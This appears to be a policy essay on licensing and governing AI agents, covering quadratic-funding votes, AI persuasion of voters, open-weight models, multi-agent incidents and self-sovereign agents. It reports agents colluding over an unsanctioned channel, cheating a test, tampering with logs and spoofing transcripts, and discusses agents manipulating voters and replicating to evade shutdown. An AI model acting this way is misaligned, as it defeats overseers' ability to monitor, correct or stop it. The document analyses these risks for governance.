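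| Trust | They know their neighbours | Most are strangers |
| Freedom to make rules | They have long had it | A regulator may overrule them |

She also described the decision to take part as a comparison of costs and benefits. A user $i$ supports new rules only if

$$B_{N,i} - B_{O,i} > C_{1,i} + C_{2,i} + C_{3,i}$$

The left side is the user's benefit under the new rules minus the benefit under the old ones. The costs on the right are those of agreeing on the rules, adapting to them, and monitoring and maintaining them. Suppose better control of the grid agent would save a typical resident £20 a year, and following each monthly vote takes her an hour, which she values at £10. She would give up time worth £120 to gain £20, so she stays at home. The butcher might gain £500 and would take part. We should therefore expect low turnout in a monthly vote on an agent that works fairly well.

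Ostrom looked for specific rules that worked everywhere, found none, and instead proposed eight broad principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, in the journal *Ecology and Society*, includes clear boundaries, a fair relation between benefits and costs, and active monitoring. Another principle is that most people affected by the rules can help to change them.

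Chandra and colleagues' scheme only partly meets this last principle. Residents decide whether the agent runs, but they don't set the quorum or the margin of support it needs. In one description of the procedure, the deployer commits to these numbers before the contributions begin. A utility that chose its own quorum would choose a low one, so the licensor or the residents should set it.

### From contributions to a computation budget

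The scheme combines two older ideas. In provision-point crowdfunding, a project goes ahead only if pledges reach a target. In quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019), many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. For the grid agent, one licence period would work as follows:

1. An outside assessor certifies the safety ceiling, and the utility posts its bond.
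2. Each verified resident holds some "governance currency", which is separate from computation. Chandra and colleagues leave open how much each person gets. The agent gets none.
3. Residents contribute for or against the agent until a deadline. The scheme holds the contributions in escrow.
4. Software calculates the effective support on each side and compares it with a quorum and a margin.
5. If the agent passes, its net support determines its computation budget, up to the ceiling, and the authority signs the licence. If it fails, contributors get their currency back, with a bonus for those who gave early.

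If supporters contribute $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and objectors contribute $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the effective supports are

$$S^+ = \left(\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} + \dots\right)^2 \qquad S^- = \left(\sqrt{z_1} + \sqrt{z_2} + \dots\right)^2$$

In the example that Chandra and colleagues give, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The objector has given more than all the supporters together, but the agent wins by 100 to 36. If the objector can pose as nine people who give 4 each, the result reverses:

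| | Effective support for | Effective support against | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objector gives 36 | $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$ | $6^2 = 36$ | 64 |
| The same objector poses as nine people | $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$ | $(9 \times 2)^2 = 324$ | −224 |

The objector spends 36 in both cases. Splitting a contribution equally among $k$ false identities multiplies its effect by $k$, so the rule that protects larger groups from rich contributors also rewards anyone who can create false identities. If contributions were simply added together, false identities would give no advantage. The scheme therefore depends completely on a reliable way to check that each contributor is a different person, which Chandra and colleagues assume but don't design.

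The agent needs more net support to start than to continue. Suppose the margins are 50 to start and 20 to continue. With net support of 35, a running agent keeps its licence, but one that isn't running can't start. The gap prevents the agent from switching on and off whenever a few people change their minds. It also favours a running agent. With effective support of 100, a lone objector can block a start by giving just over 50, but has to give just over 80 to stop an agent that is already running.

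Fixed margins would make little sense in a large city. If 10,000 people give 4 each and split evenly, net support is zero. If one of them then changes sides, net support rises to 80,000. A margin meant to require a clear majority has to grow with the square of the number of contributors.

The quorum requires $S^+$ to reach a minimum, but this does not prove broad support, as Chandra and colleagues intend. One person's effective support equals that person's contribution, so a single supporter who gives 100 meets a quorum of 100. Counting contributors would be simpler and more reliable.

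The budget that the licence releases is

$$\beta = D \times \min\left(\Gamma,\ \rho(S^+ - S^-)\right)$$

where $D$ is 1 if the agent passed and 0 if it didn't, $\Gamma$ is the safety ceiling, and $\rho$ converts net support into computation. Suppose each point of net support is worth 30 million tokens, and the ceiling is 1.7 billion, the grid agent's normal use in a month. Net support of 64 would be worth 1.92 billion, so the ceiling applies. Net support of 35 gives a running agent only 1.05 billion tokens, and it halts after about eighteen days.

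To avoid this, Chandra and colleagues require the smallest passing result to release enough computation for the agent to be useful. If the grid agent needs the full 1.7 billion tokens, each point has to release at least 85 million, and every result from 20 upwards reaches the ceiling. Stronger support then no longer increases the budget, so the conversion gives only a yes or a no. A graduated budget is more useful for an agent that can do half as much work on half the computation, such as one that runs experiments for a group of laboratories.

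### What the theorem proves

Chandra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the vote tracks how many people care about the agent and how strongly. Let $w_i$ be the most that person $i$ would be willing to contribute. The theorem uses these amounts to calculate each side's potential support, $\Phi^+$ and $\Phi^-$, with the same formula as before. An agent that isn't yet running gets a licence exactly when

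$$\Phi^+ \geq H \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi^+ - \Phi^- \geq \kappa_{\text{start}}$$

where $H$ is the quorum and $\kappa_{\text{start}}$ the margin to start.

Each side's potential support equals its total willingness to contribute multiplied by an "effective number" of backers. Five people willing to give 4 each have a total of 20 and an effective number of 5, so their potential support is 100. If one would instead give 16 and the other four 1 each, the total is still 20, but the effective number falls to 3.2 and the potential support to 64.

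The proof needs several assumptions besides a safe agent and a sufficient budget:

- Every contributor is a distinct, verified person.
- Everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Chandra and colleagues expect a similar result for private preferences but don't work it out.
- People are willing to contribute up to what the outcome is worth to them, less the early bonus. Chandra and colleagues take this property from earlier crowdfunding models and don't prove it again.
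- The community reaches a particular kind of equilibrium, in which no group could do better by acting together. This excludes the outcome in which nobody contributes because nobody else does.

The early bonus also has to be small. A resident who values the agent at 10 and contributes 4 gains 6 if it runs. If the bonus for a failed vote were 7, she would want the vote to fail.

Under the payment rules, if the agent passes, all contributions pay for its computation and oversight, including those made against it. An objector who expects to lose would therefore rather give nothing than help fund an agent she opposes. The proof misses this because one step assumes that objectors who lose get a refund, and so are no worse off for having contributed. The scheme should return objectors' contributions, or the votes will understate opposition.

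The theorem also doesn't show that the decision is good. In the example, the supporters would give up to 20 in total to have the agent, and the objector would give up to 36 to stop it. The objector may be a rich man who dislikes change, or a woman on a ventilator who fears an outage. In either case, the formula authorises the agent despite the objection. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to contribute is not the same as welfare. This is a strong reason to put protection for the worst-affected people into the licence, where no vote can remove it.

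Nobody appears to have tried the scheme on a real agent. Chandra and colleagues offer proofs and worked examples, but no trial or simulation, so evidence of how the scheme might perform comes from similar systems.

### False, absent and organised voters

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019. Its donors decide how to divide a pool of matching money, so a project gains if its supporters donate from many false accounts. To fight such accounts, Gitcoin introduced Passport in 2022, a tool that scores how likely an account is to belong to a unique person.

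Identity checks don't stop collusion between real people. The objector with 36 units could give eight friends 4 each and ask them to contribute against the agent. All nine would pass any check, and their effective support would still be 324. Software could discount contributions from people who usually contribute together, as some researchers have proposed. But if the grid agent kept cutting off one district, its residents would have a legitimate reason to contribute together, and the software would discount their contributions too.

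Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) provide more evidence. They hold funds in common and decide by votes on a blockchain, usually with one vote per token. Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, examined ten major DAOs in 2022 and found that in several of them, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power.

In July 2024, a group of large token holders in the lending organisation Compound won a vote to put tokens worth about $24 million into an investment product the group had created. The vote was 682,191 to 633,636. Compound has ten million tokens, so holders used only about 13% of the possible votes. The group dropped the plan after an outcry.

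Someone can also become a voter for just a few seconds. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about a billion dollars in cryptocurrency, used it to get more than two thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, voted to transfer its assets to himself, and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

Most of these failures depended on votes that money could buy. Giving each verified person an equal allowance of governance currency would prevent the Beanstalk attack, but it wouldn't raise turnout. If only 200 of the city's 100,000 residents contribute, a property company that persuades its 150 employees in the city to take part will control the result.

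### An agent that influences its voters

Chandra and colleagues regard manipulation by the agent as the central unsolved problem. An AI agent may be able to talk to the people who decide whether to pay for it, unlike a bridge funded by ordinary crowdfunding. Nobody has shown how to build a scheme that is robust to this influence. Such a scheme would reach the same decision from $\theta$, what residents would want without the agent's influence, as from $\tilde{\theta}$, what they want after it, as long as the two differ by no more than some amount $\delta$.

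*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how far an AI system can shift opinions. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a person. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers compared this change with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

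| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, their effect was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

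The fourth experiment is closer to the scheme's contributions because it involved money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

For a rough sense of the effect on a vote, suppose 10,000 residents split evenly and contribute equally, and the agent needs a ten-point lead, so 500 opponents have to change sides. Among the experiment's participants who started out opposed, 48% supported the proposal after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. At these rates, an AI system would need about 1,040 conversations and human canvassers at least 1,470. The canvassers would talk for about 340 hours and cost about £48,000 at the experiment's pay rate, whereas the AI could hold all its conversations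 in one evening. The AI's lower cost and greater speed may matter more than its greater skill.

Real residents may be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas many residents would ignore a message about the grid. The persuaders were also strangers, and a neighbour might do better than a canvasser or an AI.

The effects faded too. Among 2,782 participants asked again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. With monthly licences, though, the persuasion only has to last until the deadline, and the agent can try again next month, so the fading is less reassuring than it would be if the city voted once in ten years. Short licences make an agent easier to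 stop, but they also give it more chances to influence the vote. It is still unknown whether the effect grows with repeated conversations.

An agent can also influence a vote without talking to voters. In the week before the deadline, the grid agent could give most residents a slightly better supply at the expense of one small district. Because the formula favours broad support, many mildly pleased people would outweigh a few who had suffered badly. If the utility adjusted the agent each month to improve the chances of renewal, the agent could end up favouring large districts before each vote without intending to influence the result.

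### Safeguards against manipulation

Chandra and colleagues offer three partial safeguards. One is to make the bond depend on an established finding of harm, not on the agent's popularity. This makes manipulation less profitable but doesn't protect the vote itself.

Another option is to separate the agent's work from its governance. This should work quite well for the grid agent, which doesn't need to write to residents about its licence, so a monitor can block such messages. It is much harder for a forum moderator whose job includes explaining its decisions to the members who vote on its authorisation. The separation also doesn't restrain the utility, which could use a different AI system to campaign for the licence.

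The last safeguard is to treat a halt as a pause with a review, which gives people time to notice that a rival or a misleading campaign has turned voters against a useful agent. But it protects a harmful agent for just as long. The licensor should therefore be able to suspend an agent immediately when there is evidence of danger, and use the slower procedure when the agent has only lost popularity.

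A licence could also limit the length and speed of replies from any AI system that discusses the vote. In the persuasion experiments, AI typically wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI system under these limits could still be as persuasive as an elite debater and talk to every resident at once, so the licence should also cap the number of conversations.

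Labels and warnings look weaker, since earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling people AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive. Participants in their own study were also bad at spotting false claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Residents probably can't check what an AI campaign tells them, so an independent body would have to check it for them.

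### ETHOS, panels and review boards

Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, propose a broader scheme called ETHOS. It would put AI agents in a global registry and sort them into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare, mass surveillance | Ban |
| High | Medical diagnosis, courts, financial management | Strict oversight, audits and continuous monitoring |
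| Moderate | Customer service, education | Disclosure, privacy rules and checks for bias |
| Minimal | Personal assistants | Self-certification |

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) would approve high-risk agents and change the rules. An agent that met the standards would get a non-transferable certificate, which software could revoke after a breach.

ETHOS gives more weight to experts and to participants with good reputations, while quadratic funding gives more weight to the number of supporters. Experts can help judge whether a diagnostic agent is accurate, but their expertise doesn't show whose district should lose power first. Developers, regulators and auditors would also vote alongside the people an agent affects, who could easily be a minority. The home assistant would certify itself as low-risk, although it has access to a bank account. Chaffer and colleagues suggest insurance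 for assistants that make expensive mistakes. They acknowledge that ETHOS is a concept that has no empirical validation and needs pilot programmes.

Ruan and Zhang's design is further from what Chandra and colleagues mean by participation. AI agents propose and vote on the working rules, while people set the basic limits and judge the results. This might suit a market in which agents trade with one another, but for the grid it would give the vote to the system that the residents want to control.

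A simpler institution, such as a citizens' panel, may serve the city better. A citizens' panel is a group of residents, selected by lot, that hears evidence and deliberates before it decides. Ireland had 99 randomly selected citizens consider abortion, among other questions, before its 2018 referendum. A panel doesn't need a currency, and false identities are useless against it because the city selects the members. Its members can hear from both the utility and its critics, and the city can control their contact with AI systems while they sit. But a few dozen people are easier to bribe than ten thousand.

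A random panel can also leave out the people with the most at stake. If one resident in 500 depends on a ventilator, a panel of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The city should reserve a seat for a resident who depends on a ventilator.

Review boards are smaller still. In the United States, a board that reviews research on human subjects needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It can suspend a study it has approved. In clinical trials, a separate monitoring board can examine results while the trial continues and recommend that it stop. Chandra and colleagues compare a mandatory vote to such a board. The board is better in one respect, because its members look at the evidence of harm before they decide, but it is much weaker as a form of participation, since patients rarely choose the members.

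For the grid agent, the city could have a panel decide once a year which districts and uses have priority, and a review board check each month whether the agent had followed those priorities. Any resident could object at any time, and objections from a set number of verified residents would require the board to hold a public hearing. A false campaign could cause an unnecessary hearing, but couldn't start or stop the agent.

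## Agents that resist licensing, and the controls that remain

A panel and a review board can govern the grid agent because one utility runs it for one city. Few other agents are tied so clearly to one operator and one place. Chandra and colleagues scored eight kinds of agent on five of their seven conditions. All eight have a bounded community, so the table below omits that condition.

| Agent | Reversible | Scales with computation | Contested | Provable outcomes | Fit |
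|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or other municipal allocation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Treasury or settings of a DAO | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Shared scientific computing or automated laboratory | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong |
| Maintenance of open-source software | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Environmental or infrastructure control | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Medium |
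| Community content moderation | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Medium |
| Public services, such as benefits | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Medium |
| Commercial agent owned by a cooperative | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Medium |

The scores are based on judgement, with no reported measurements to support them. Every agent with a strong fit falls short on at most one condition, and only partly. The scoring seems too generous for the DAO treasury. A blockchain transfer usually can't be reversed unless the recipient agrees, and a single vote stripped Beanstalk of its assets.

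Chandra and colleagues also name four kinds of agent that are poorly suited to a vote: consumer chatbots, personal assistants, adversarial trading agents, and weapons or anything else that takes irreversible physical action. An agent unsuited to a vote may still be suited to an ordinary licence.

| Suitable regime | Agent | Missing property |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and vote | The grid agent | None that rules out either, although nobody can give back lost hours of power |
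| Licence and vote | Forum moderator | Provable harm, so penalties are hard to justify |
| Licence only | Hosted personal assistant | A bounded community |
| Licence only | Trading agent on a regulated exchange | A legitimate electorate |
| Licence only | Agent that takes irreversible actions behind a check | Reversibility, so a later vote can't correct a mistake |
| Neither | The home assistant | Confinement, metering and an outside party that can stop it |
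| Neither | Group of agents with no common deployer | Someone who answers for the group |
| Neither | Self-sovereign agent | A deployer, and anyone who can stop it |

### Agents that run from open weights

The home assistant and a hosted assistant can do the same work with the same model. But a company that hosts an assistant can log its actions, cap its token use, withdraw a faulty version and close an account, and a licensor can require the company to do so. A developer that has released a model's weights can do none of this to the copies. Owners can also train a downloaded model further, which may remove the refusals its developer built in.

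How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

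The true gap may be nearly eight months rather than four. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. This argument relies on private tests, but some testers may reach open models through outside services that run them badly. For practical work, the gap may matter less than either figure suggests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

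On either estimate, a rule that covers only hosted agents delays dangerous uses by less than a year. If a licensor stops hosted agents from doing something dangerous in January, someone can probably do it with an open model by September. The delay is still useful if banks and utilities use it to fix the weaknesses that hosted agents have exposed.

The home assistant will lag further behind, because the best open models are too large for an ordinary home computer. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. The assistant's owner could rent a bigger machine, but a cloud company would then host the agent and could meter it or shut it down.

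### Assistants, traders and irreversible actions

A hosted assistant has an identifiable provider that can stop it. The licensor's main difficulty is predicting what the assistant will do, since its scope is as wide as its users' requests. An assistant with 30 tools has 435 possible pairs of tools, and the grid agent's register shows that two permitted actions are enough for a leak. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 for every pair, the licensor would need about 1.3 million faultless runs. For every set of three tools, it would need about 12 million. A large provider might be able to complete 1.3 million runs once, but not for every update. It is more practical to license the riskiest functions and leave the rest to general duties on the provider.

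Licensing functions separately doesn't cover rare catastrophes, which is one reason Chandra and colleagues exclude consumer chatbots. A chatbot may not need any tools to help someone make a weapon, in which case there is no separate function to license. The provider's safeguards for the whole model matter more here.

Trading agents pose almost the opposite problem. Their scope is narrow and an exchange records every order, but nobody could hold a sensible vote on them. If an agent profits at the expense of fifty rival traders, all fifty have a reason to vote against it, whether it cheats or trades better than they do. An exchange can license the agent instead, as India's exchanges do, because every order passes through a broker that can refuse it. A decentralised exchange uses software to match orders without a broker, so the licensor loses that check.

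Agents that take irreversible actions can also be licensed, as surgeons are. But the licensor needs evidence in advance, which is hard to get when the action is rare. An agent that takes one irreversible action a month would need 250 years to complete 3,000. Unless a simulator can reproduce the conditions well, a person should approve each action. For weapons, even that approval may not be enough to justify a licence.

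### Groups of agents

Licensing each agent separately doesn't govern what the agents do together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish groups by the rules that their members share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The utility's forty instances are an example.
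- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The grid agent might buy reserve power from other utilities' agents in a common market.
- In an open environment, no central authority governs the agents. Home assistants that book and cancel restaurant tables work in this way.

The deployer can use fewer of the controls at each step. In the common market, the utility can switch off its own agent but not a competitor's. The market's rules could address this by requiring members to suspend an agent when the market operator asks. Nobody can make such a request of thousands of assistant owners who have no connection to each other.

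Even a single organisation can lose control of a group of agents that it owns. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. According to Greenblatt's summary with the same title (2026), the roughly 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes and used the board between 7 and 13 July. They were taking a test of hacking skill. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

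noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Their apparent motive for the attack was to find out how the scoring software worked.

OpenAI owned the agents and the computers they ran on, so identity and stoppability were not the main problem. Confinement failed because agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate. Observability also failed. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A licensor that relied on transcripts would have been misled about some of the agents, so licensors need records from software that the agents can't alter.

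A licence for a group of agents could name the channels its members may use to communicate and treat the use of any other channel as a breach. Monitoring each pair of members separately would be impractical in a large group, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs.

The evidence about this incident is unusually good, but the investigators had little time and worked on OpenAI's terms. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. A licensor would need a legal right to enter and would probably have to stay longer.

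### Self-sovereign agents

The model's weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack, and the agents didn't copy them or try to get other computers to run on. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that someone could therefore have cut the power as a last resort.

A self-sovereign agent would have no plug for an owner to pull. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define it as a persistent AI system that acquires and spends what it needs to keep operating, without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels:

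| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earn enough to pay its own costs | The host shuts it down, whatever its bank balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new instances elsewhere without human help | Several hosts remove instances faster than new ones appear |
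| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its strategies, tools and code when conditions change | Removal on the same scale, against an agent that adapts to it |

The agent reaches level 2 when its expected income covers its costs over some period, such as a week:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

$R$ is its revenue. $C$ includes the cost of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It reaches level 3 when new instances appear faster than others remove them:

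$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Meeting the second condition makes survival possible but doesn't guarantee it. In a standard population model, each instance produces new ones at a constant rate and faces removal at a constant rate, independently of the rest. The chance that a group of $n$ instances eventually dies out is then

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)^n$$

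If new instances appear 20% faster than existing ones are removed, a population that starts with one instance still has an 83% chance of dying out. The chance falls to 16% for a population that starts with ten, and to almost zero for one that starts with fifty. These figures assume that instances are removed independently, whereas one cloud company could remove all those it hosts at once. But the formula suggests that the same effort by authorities would achieve much more while there are few instances than it would later.

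Nobody has publicly shown an agent that meets both conditions for long. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, and a model that its maker says costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. These figures come from different systems and leave out some costs, so they show only that breaking even for a week is plausible. In 2025, leading agents completed 2.5% of the work in a benchmark of real freelance projects to a professional standard, but agents have improved a lot since.

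Some projects come closer in a narrow setting. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, which has run agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets since 2024. The agents issue tokens to fund themselves and produce successors. Some survived under market pressure and others died out. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects depend on one source of income, usually novelty coins, so a change in a platform's rules can end them.

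In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen claimed to have built the first AI that earns its existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes the experiment but gives no figures for its income or survival. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the models. If the agent depends on such a company, the company can end its sovereignty by closing its account.

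That dependence may not last, because open models lag only a short time behind closed ones. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, notes that agents had limited abilities when Wen made his claim and have advanced considerably since, according to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*. According to Hyperdimensional, today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities. This is a forecast based on what agents can do in other tasks, since nobody has observed a fully self-sovereign agent.

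Hayum describes three ways one could arise. Someone could tell an agent to survive or give it a task that it can never finish, or the agent could conclude that survival is the best way to do its job. The last resembles the argument that long-term planners would have a reason to escape human control. Hu and Fangting add a more ordinary route, in which the owner dies and the agent keeps running. On a blockchain, such an agent freezes when its wallet is empty, but anyone can revive it by sending money. A daily login requirement, like India's for trading software, would cut off such an agent if a firm enforced it.

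### Making other firms refuse

A licensor that can't reach an agent can often reach the firms the agent needs. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to these firms, including websites, which can remove an agent's listings, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), which can freeze its funds. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing and making fully automated participation more costly. Hayum recommends new laws on identity checks, cyber security and payments.

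The duty could simply require banks, cloud companies and large platforms to ask for an entry in an agent register, and to refuse or restrict any agent without one. The home assistant could still draft emails on its owner's computer, but it would have to be registered before moving money.

This control still depends on identity, because the firm has to recognise an agent before it can refuse one. Suppose a bank has a million accounts and unregistered agents operate 1% of them. A detector flags 90% of the accounts operated by these agents and wrongly flags 1% of the accounts that people operate themselves. The bank would then flag 9,000 accounts operated by agents and 9,900 operated by people. If it closed every flagged account, more than half of the closed accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

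A bank should therefore respond to a flag with a milder measure, such as lowering the payment limit until the customer confirms in person. It could also skip detection for the riskiest payments and require a fresh human confirmation for each one. Neither measure stops a person from lending or selling an identity to an agent.

How well refusal works also depends on how many providers take part. If nine out of ten cloud companies refuse unregistered agents, a self-sovereign agent can move to the tenth. Partial refusal may still make the agent unprofitable. If using the remaining hosts and payment services raises its costs by 30%, an agent that needed $168 a week now needs about $218, which is as effective as a ban if the agent was barely breaking even.

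### Regulating the company

A regulator could license or audit the companies that build or host agents, instead of each agent. US state bills that work through companies or their auditors include Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The developer of a certified product could have used the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct.

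This approach avoids the problem of counting agents. An auditor can examine how a company tests its models, restricts their access and responds to incidents, however many instances it runs. The approach can also cover agents before they are deployed. A licence to operate a deployed agent would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking an internal test, but a duty on OpenAI to confine its agents during tests would have applied.

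Company-level regulation still depends on a company controlling the agent and on someone being able to observe how it exercises that control. It suits the hosted assistant well. With an open model, an audit is useful only just before the developer releases the weights. It could require the developer to test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.

Good procedures are also weaker evidence than good behaviour. A certified company may still release a faulty agent, and the certificate could make it harder for an injured person to win compensation. Developers who choose their own certifiers have a reason to pick lenient ones, so the state would need to compare incidents among companies with different certifiers and withdraw a certifier's designation if its clients did badly.

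### Liability and prohibition

Liability requires proof of harm and a party that can pay. Courts can already consider claims against a chatbot's makers. Qu and colleagues note that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss a product liability suit against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Such a suit is straightforward when a company hosts the system, but much harder after an open model has passed through several owners, each of whom may have changed it.

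Like Arbel and colleagues, Qu and colleagues see a use for limited legal personality, under which a court could fine an agent and an insurer could cover it. But they warn that full personality could shield the people behind an agent. They prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, while anyone who materially enables the agent or profits from it remains liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

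Liability may work better against early self-funding agents than the word "sovereign" suggests. Qu and colleagues expect developers to begin with designs that pay them some of the agent's income, since that is the commercial reason to build one. A court could then follow the payments to whoever receives them. If an agent kept all its income, there would be no such payments to follow, and liability could deter its creator only before the release, and only if the creator expected to be identified.

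A ban applies to the people who would build or release an agent, so it doesn't require a way to measure or stop the agent itself, but it must clearly define what those people may not do. "No self-sovereign agents" is a poor definition, because an agent may become self-sovereign gradually, without its developer ever intending it. A ban on deliberately releasing an agent that no one can stop would be easier to apply. Hyperdimensional describes meetings with well-resourced people who say they intend to release swarms of such agents, as performance art or because they believe that computation can't be dangerous.

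A ban would have little effect on someone who releases an agent anonymously. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, Hayum concludes that the United States must also prepare for prevention to fail and limit the damage sovereign agents could do. For the city, this means the substations should reject every command without a valid permit, whoever sends it.

### Can the law require agents to be governable?

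Chandra and colleagues score an agent's characteristics to decide whether it can be governed, but engineers choose many of those characteristics. The grid agent is confined because the substations check its commands, but the same model would not be if it could operate the switches directly. Cars, like agents, have no natural identity; they have number plates because the law requires them. On this view, a legislature should forbid people to deploy agents it can't govern, instead of treating agents' characteristics as fixed.

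Hu and Fangting test a rule of this kind in a work of design fiction. Their invented technical standard, dated 2035, requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then alternate between defending the rule and attacking it. An attacker fakes an owner's death to take over her agents, so the defenders add independent witnesses and waiting periods. In the last round, an agent formally meets every requirement by hiring people to pass the identity checks and inventing a human owner for itself.

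They conclude that the game doesn't reach a stable outcome, because each repair makes a verified human identity more valuable to fake. They add that the repairs bring back registrars, notaries and courts, which blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. They played both sides with help from language models, so this is a thought experiment. Still, they identify a real weakness in any rule that software enforces without anyone meeting the owner.

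The disagreement is largely about who can remove a required feature. The law can require a hosted assistant to have an identifier, a log, a meter and a stop button, because these are on the provider's servers, where an inspector could notice if the provider removed them. The developer of an open model can build in the same features, but the owner of a home assistant that runs the model can delete them in private. Some properties can't be built in, because no design can give a personal assistant a bounded community or let it take back an email that someone has read.

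The law can do more by regulating an agent's connections to outside systems than by regulating the model. Parliament can't ensure that every copy of a model has a working stop button, but it can require that banks accept large automated payments, and substations accept switching commands, only through a service that has one. An owner who removes the stop button then loses the connection. Whether an agent can be governed in this sense depends on how the bank or utility designs its system.

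### Compliance, open models and large firms

Critics object that such rules bind only people who would have behaved well anyway. Qu and colleagues similarly write that regulation may reduce the number of compliant deployments of self-sovereign agents without eliminating anonymous ones. Hyperdimensional makes the stronger claim that self-sovereign agents are inevitable under any regulation.

The objection that agents can ignore the law is largely right about rules for the agent's owner. It is weaker against duties on banks and cloud companies, which have licences and assets to lose. An agent that ignores the law may still need a law-abiding bank. Reducing the number of dangerous agents is also worthwhile even if some remain, since a small group is far more likely to die out than a large one.

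Another objection is that the burden falls on open development. People use open models to keep private data on their own machines, and researchers use them to study how models work. Hayum wants the United States to lead international efforts to limit the release of open weights. Hyperdimensional suggests that people may need more open models to defend themselves, because attackers will have capable agents anyway. American limits alone would achieve little, since Chinese companies develop GLM and Kimi.

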